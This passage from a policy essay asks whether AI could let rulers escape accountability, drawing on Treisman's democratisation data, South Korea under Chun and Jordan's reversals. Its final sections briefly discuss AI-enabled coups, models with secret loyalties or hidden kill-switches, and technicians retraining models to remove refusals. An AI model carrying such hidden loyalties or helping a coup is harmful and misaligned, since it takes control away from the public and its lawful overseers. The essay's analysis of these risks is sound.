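The outcomes can also occur together. Judging by the oil states, the most likely combination is large privileges for a few insiders and public services that depend on how much the ruler still fears the public. If AI also removed that fear, services would depend on the ruler's goodwill, which Equatorial Guinea's record suggests is unreliable.

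### What labour's share of income can tell us

If the American economy were starting to need workers less, their share of national income would probably fall. In the US national accounts, employees' pay and benefits made up slightly more than half of gross domestic income in the early 2020s, down from a peak around 1970.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, put labour's share at about 60 percent and described it as stable for over a century. That figure is higher than some other measures, partly because it includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people.

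The fall in employees' share of income is consistent with machines replacing workers, but much of it came before modern AI, and it could have other causes, such as higher profits at companies that face little competition. A smaller share also does not mean that workers are poorer. In the tax example above, wages rose even though workers' share fell from 60 to 56 percent, and wages also rise as the share falls in Bastani and colleagues' main model.

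More importantly, the share measures what workers earn and is a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped working. The people who run a country's electricity grid receive a tiny part of its income, but they could halt most of its economy within hours. Workers could also lose their leverage before their wages, if employers kept machines to replace them only during strikes. It would be more useful to know how much a general strike would reduce output, how much government revenue comes from wages, and how many police officers and soldiers would have to obey for a ruler to put the strike down.

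## When do limited concessions grow into real accountability?

Some rulers have lost power by trying to save their regimes through reform. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reinvigorate the Communist Party and keep the Soviet Union intact, but by the end of 1991 the party had lost power and the union had dissolved. If reform usually ends this way, selective concessions are a poor way to protect a narrow ruling group, and a government that used AI to grant more demands might lose power sooner. The history of democratisation since 1800 suggests that concessions sometimes backfire. The cases of South Korea and Jordan, which both loosened controls in the 1980s, suggest that the result depends on whether opponents can organise and who controls the political rules.

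### How often rulers lose power by mistake

Treisman studied countries that became more democratic between 1800 and 2015. He identified 316 episodes using eight definitions of democratisation, then dropped 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform. He wrote a synopsis of each of the remaining 270, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, newspapers, memoirs and other sources. He then rated whether the rulers had deliberately chosen democracy for one of five reasons that theorists have proposed, and whether a mistake had contributed. Both ratings used a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". He counted a choice as a mistake if another feasible choice would have given the ruler a better expected result, even if the ruler could not have known this.

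Averaged across the eight definitions, mistakes probably or very probably contributed to 74 percent of democratisations. In 23 percent, rulers chose reform without making a clear mistake, and in the other 3 percent they fell without making one. The table gives the range across definitions for several kinds of mistake, and one episode can include more than one kind.

| Mistake | Share of democratisations |
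|---|---|
| Making concessions that strengthened the opposition | 8–12% |
| Refusing concessions that might have divided it | 9–15% |
| Using violence that provoked more opposition | 16–29% |
| Failing to use force, surveillance or censorship that might have worked | 10–15% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 19–27% |
| Needlessly alienating the army or security services | 19–30% |

Backfiring concessions were therefore no more common than backfiring refusals. The figure for concessions may understate the danger of reform, because an election with real opponents is also a concession, and rulers mishandled elections about twice as often. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, lost a plebiscite on his rule. He had been so sure of winning that his team tried to make fraud impossible.

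Treisman's study cannot show how risky concessions are, because it covers only countries that democratised and does not count concessions after which the regime survived. A tenth of its 270 cases, or 27, involved concessions that led to democracy. Those 27 would be about 3 percent of the total if rulers made 1,000 comparable concessions in those two centuries, but more than half if they made only 50. Treisman makes no general causal claim.

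His judgements also depend on hindsight. The ratings are fairly consistent, since an assistant who independently coded 14 of the episodes agreed that mistakes contributed to 12 of them. But it is easy to find something a fallen ruler could have done better without knowing whether it would have kept him in power.

Treisman's results give little support to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that rulers share power to make their promises believable. Popular unrest preceded 75 to 84 percent of democratisations, as they would expect, but only 4 to 6 percent fit the rest of their argument. In the other cases, the protesters often overthrew the ruler or wanted something other than money. South Korea is one of the few cases that Treisman thinks probably fit.

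### What South Korea's opposition gained from a limited opening

General Chun Doo Hwan took power in a coup after the assassination of the previous military ruler in 1979. In May 1980 his troops violently suppressed an uprising in the city of Kwangju. His government then barred 567 politicians and intellectuals from politics, and no genuine opposition party could run in the 1981 election.

From 1983 Chun relaxed some of these controls. The political scientist Joan Cho explains in *Seeds of Mobilization* (2024) that Chun thought his regime was fairly stable and wanted favourable public opinion before a legislative election in 1985, the Asian Games in 1986 and the Olympics in 1988. He had also expanded the universities, partly to please families who wanted places for their children, and tightened graduation standards, hoping to keep the extra students too busy to protest.

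The new policy let students organise legally. The previous government had twice broken up national student networks, and activists had worked underground for years. In 1984 they began to rebuild elected student councils, and within two years almost every university had one. Students from 23 universities formed a national federation in April 1985. A month later, about 40,000 students at 80 universities protested over the Kwangju killings. Seoul's share of student protests fell from 83 percent in 1984 to 45 percent in 1987 as the movement spread to the provinces, where most of the new university places were.

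Chun also allowed a real opposition party, the New Korea Democratic Party, to compete in the February 1985 election. He hoped his opponents would split into rival parties, and he scheduled the vote for winter to keep turnout low. Instead, nearly 85 percent of voters turned out. The ruling party won 35 percent of the vote, but the new party, less than a month old, won 29 percent and easily beat it in Seoul.

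The campaign gave students and opposition politicians practice in working together. The party nominated a former student leader who had been on death row, and students handed out leaflets and spoke against the government at rallies. The party also demanded a new constitution with direct presidential elections, which workers, journalists and students could all support for their own reasons.

The results showed how unpopular the government was. Steven Butler (1985), writing from Seoul two months later, said that people who knew Chun described the vote as a great personal shock to him. The vote could not remove him, because an electoral college chose the president, and the electoral law still gave his party a comfortable majority in the legislature. But Koreans who had kept their opinions to themselves now knew that millions of others shared them. Kuran thought this kind of information could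 start a revolution.

Chun could still have reversed all this. When he restored the political rights of 14 prominent politicians soon after the election, he warned against a return to "the old era". The Los Angeles Times' *Korean Tightrope* took this to mean that he would tolerate dissent within limits and could always bring back stricter controls.

Chun tried to reimpose limits in April 1987 by ending discussion of a new constitution. In May, Catholic priests revealed that the police had tortured a student to death. On 10 June, between 240,000 and 400,000 people, by different counts, demonstrated in 22 cities, and the protests kept growing. On 29 June Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae Woo, promised direct presidential elections, a freer press and the release of political prisoners. The New Republic's *Seoul Searching* reported that people had expected only enough concessions to stop the rioting,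 but that Roh had offered the opposition everything it asked for.

### When voting calmed people down

Cho also found evidence that Chun's strategy worked in part of the country. She recorded 1,194 protests between April and June 1987 and compared 210 counties, allowing for differences such as population, unemployment and earlier protests. Counties where the opposition party had won more than 32 percent of the vote in 1985 had about 64 percent fewer protests than otherwise similar counties. She thinks voting gave discontented people a safer way to express themselves.

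This calming effect was weaker where more students lived. Cho's estimates imply that strong opposition voting went with about 89 percent fewer protests in a county where students were 2 percent of the population, but only about 44 percent fewer where they were 5 percent. She used the number of students as a stand-in for student organisations because records of the organisations are incomplete. Students may also have protested more because they were young and had no jobs to lose. Still, the pattern fits her account, in which organisers turned an election campaign into a movement, while people without organisers voted but did not go on to protest.

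This qualifies the hypothesis about selective responsiveness, because the same concession could protect the regime in one county and endanger it in another. A ruler would therefore want to offer elections or a complaint hotline only after breaking up the organisations that could exploit them. Chun did the opposite by letting the student councils return a year before the election.

Roh's promise also did not immediately remove the ruling group from power. He won the presidential election in December 1987 because the two main opposition leaders ran against each other. According to Freedom House's *Enabling Environments for Civic Movements and the Dynamics of Democratic Transition* (2008), the two opposition parties then controlled parliament together, and the new constitution limited the president to one five-year term and took away his power to dissolve parliament. One of the opposition leaders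 won the 1992 presidential election, but only after joining the ruling party. An opposition candidate first won the presidency in 1997, ten years after the concession.

### Jordan opens and closes again

Jordan's political opening also began with riots, which broke out in April 1989 after the government cut subsidies under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. King Hussein expected further cuts to cause more anger, and MERIP's *Don't Blink* (2002) describes his limited liberalisation as a way to channel and deflate that anger. He held a parliamentary election that year, then lifted martial law and legalised political parties.

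The voters elected many opposition members, which became a problem when the king wanted to make peace with Israel. Before the 1993 election, the government changed the voting rules. Voters could previously choose as many candidates as their district had seats, so they could support both a relative and a party they agreed with. Now they had one vote, and many gave it to the relative. TIMEP (2022), a research institute that studies the Middle East, says the new districts also overrepresented rural areas and favoured tribal candidates whom the regime considered loyal. The new parliament comfortably ratified the peace treaty. A 1997 law gave the government sweeping powers to censor the press, and in 2001 the king's successor postponed the next election.

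*The Effects of the Peace Process on Political Liberalization in Jordan* (1999) dates the start of Jordan's retreat from liberalization to the Madrid peace conference of 1991, while MERIP dates it to the 1994 treaty. *Deliberalization in Jordan* (2003) argues that the monarchy used both liberalization and its reversal to survive. More than thirty years after the riots, *Political reform as regime survival strategy in the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan* (Csicsmann, 2024) concluded that political reforms still served mainly to keep the regime in place, although it was too early to judge those the king launched in 2021.

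Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) includes Jordan only for an episode in 1951–2. Jordan's political opening in 1989 was too limited to count, so the data on how concessions end omit one that helped a monarchy survive.

Jordan's opposition also had legal parties, campaign experience and evidence of public support, but the king could change the electoral law before the next vote. Some of his opponents may also have had reason to accept a partial opening, since a party with some seats and a legal newspaper could lose them by demanding more. The political scientist Daniel Brumberg points out that secular and Islamist opposition groups in Jordan, Morocco and several other Arab states acquiesced to their governments and sometimes supported them.

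### Five tests of a responsive government

These cases suggest five questions that could help to separate a ruling group that is entrenching itself from a government that is becoming accountable.

1. Can the ruler withdraw the benefit at will? Jordan's king could rewrite the electoral law. A benefit is safer if a court or an independent legislature can stop its removal.
2. Does the government answer organised demands as well as individual ones? A good sign would be a union that wins a wage claim and still exists the following year.
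3. Can outsiders set the agenda? Korean officials wanted to discuss stability, but the opposition made the constitution the main issue.
4. Do independent bodies see the data? Otherwise citizens have only the government's word that it kept its promises.
5. Can the rulers lose office? The best evidence is that they have lost and left.

A government can pass some of these tests long before it passes the last. South Korea's opposition was setting the agenda by 1985 but did not win the presidency until 1997. Changes in the results of the first four tests might give early warning of either outcome, though two countries are too few to establish this.

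The table applies the questions to Beijing's 12345 complaint hotline and to Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for investigation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Smart Check with five other state AI systems across democracies and autocracies.

| Test | Beijing's hotline | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Can the ruler withdraw the benefit? | Yes. Party leaders could close the hotline or narrow what it accepts | Not easily. National law gives a right to welfare, and applicants can go to court |
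| Does it answer organised demands? | It mostly handles individual requests, and officials decide what to do about shared ones | Partly. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the model, but the city tested it anyway |
| Can outsiders set the agenda? | The city chooses which common problems to work on | Elected opposition councillors and the press can force a debate |
| Do independent bodies see the data? | The city publishes its own success rates | Journalists were able to examine the model and its results |
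| Can the rulers lose office? | Not through an election | Yes, at the next council election |

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check in 2023 after a trial showed that it was biased, and nobody had to lose an election first. Smart Check and Beijing's hotline do different jobs, so comparing them is weak evidence of which city gives better service, and Beijing may well fix more streetlights. But a Beijing resident who is unhappy with how the hotline works can complain only to the government that runs it.

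An elected government can also do badly on these tests. The Dutch tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and they waited years for a hearing. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the next election and he returned to office. He was accountable in the sense used here because voters could have removed him, though this did little to help the parents.

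The last test could also mislead if elected officials no longer made the important decisions. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might happen in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, which is not a forecast based on data, nobody has a job, and American candidates compete by offering better state payments. Biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose those candidates. Voters get richer and can change presidents, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. The scenario shows why one should also ask whether an election has ever forced the suspected ruling group to give up something it wanted to keep.

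### Which of these conditions AI could change

Citizens' ability to organise is the most vulnerable condition. In 1973 Korean students built a secret network. A core group at one university contacted leaders at two others in Seoul, and students from the first university contacted two universities in the provinces, whose members then recruited nearby. Police with modern phone records might have traced most of the network from one member. The councils of 1985 worked in public, so Chun would have learned little from surveillance about who led them. He would still have had to decide whether to arrest those leaders, with the Olympics three years away.

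AI might also stop rulers from making some of the mistakes that have led to democracy. Von Knebel argues that difficulty in processing information used to be one of dictators' main weaknesses, and that AI could reduce it. With an accurate forecast, Pinochet might never have called his plebiscite. But better forecasts would not do much for rulers who ignore good advice, as some do. In 1848 Adolphe Thiers begged Louis Philippe to add fifty or a hundred thousand voters to the electorate. The king said this was impossible because he would lose his majority, and he was overthrown.

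Citizens could use the same technology to check on the government. A tenants' association could have a model read ten years of city budgets, list every promise to repair their buildings, and compare the list with what the city paid for. This used to take a research staff. It works only if the city publishes its accounts, so access to data belongs among the tests.

Hadshar hopes that AI tools will also help large numbers of people coordinate, so that the majority can act on its interests faster. She recognises that coup plotters could use the same tools. The Korean evidence suggests another limit, since councils and a legal party turned discontent into lasting pressure there. An app that gathered a crowd for one afternoon would be a poor substitute for those organisations if the government could block it the next day.

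### Proposals to keep power divided

Hadshar favours, among other measures, giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature with its own system could check a ministry's claims about a million complaint files, and a court could examine evidence as quickly as the prosecutors who produced it. Extending access to opposition parties would let them prepare a budget or investigate a contract without relying on the civil service.

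The case for giving legislators, judges and opposition parties access to AI rests so far on an analogy with older checks and balances. South Korea offers some indirect support, because a small legal opening there greatly helped an opposition that was able to use it. But access would do little where one party appoints the legislators and judges. A government that supplied its opponents' AI could also cut it off before an election, so they would need a supplier and a budget that the executive did not control.

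The evidence for outside auditing is somewhat better. In Amsterdam, officials stopped using a model after testing revealed bias, but that is one case, in a city whose government was willing to look for problems. Sania and colleagues found that oversight often fails in practice. Users ignore the procedures meant to keep a human in charge, and systems run by security and military bodies often escape formal review. When several agencies and companies share a system, each can leave responsibility to the others. An audit therefore needs someone with the power to switch the system off.

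Audits can also shift power instead of dividing it. Hadshar gives the example of checking AI models for secret loyalties, which might stop a company from staging a coup. The same check would remove a hidden safeguard that a well-meaning company had installed to disable its models if a government misused them. Government oversight has a similar problem, because it protects the public from AI companies by giving officials more control over those companies.

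A public rule would avoid some of this difficulty. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends rules against AI systems assisting in them. A law could, for example, forbid state AI systems to help detain legislators or cancel an election, and auditors could test whether the models refuse. Because the restriction would be public, neither the company nor the government would have to trust a secret one.

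Such a law may not be enough. The French constitution of 1848 forbade the president to dissolve the Assembly, but in 1851 he used soldiers to dissolve it. Marx said the troops were won over with champagne and sausages. Software cannot be won over that way, but the people who maintain it can retrain it or replace it with a model that obeys. The limit therefore depends on who is allowed to change the model and how well that rule is enforced. Governments could test this before relying on it by asking a team with the same access as their own technicians to try to remove the restriction, and seeing whether anyone outside the executive notices in time to stop them.
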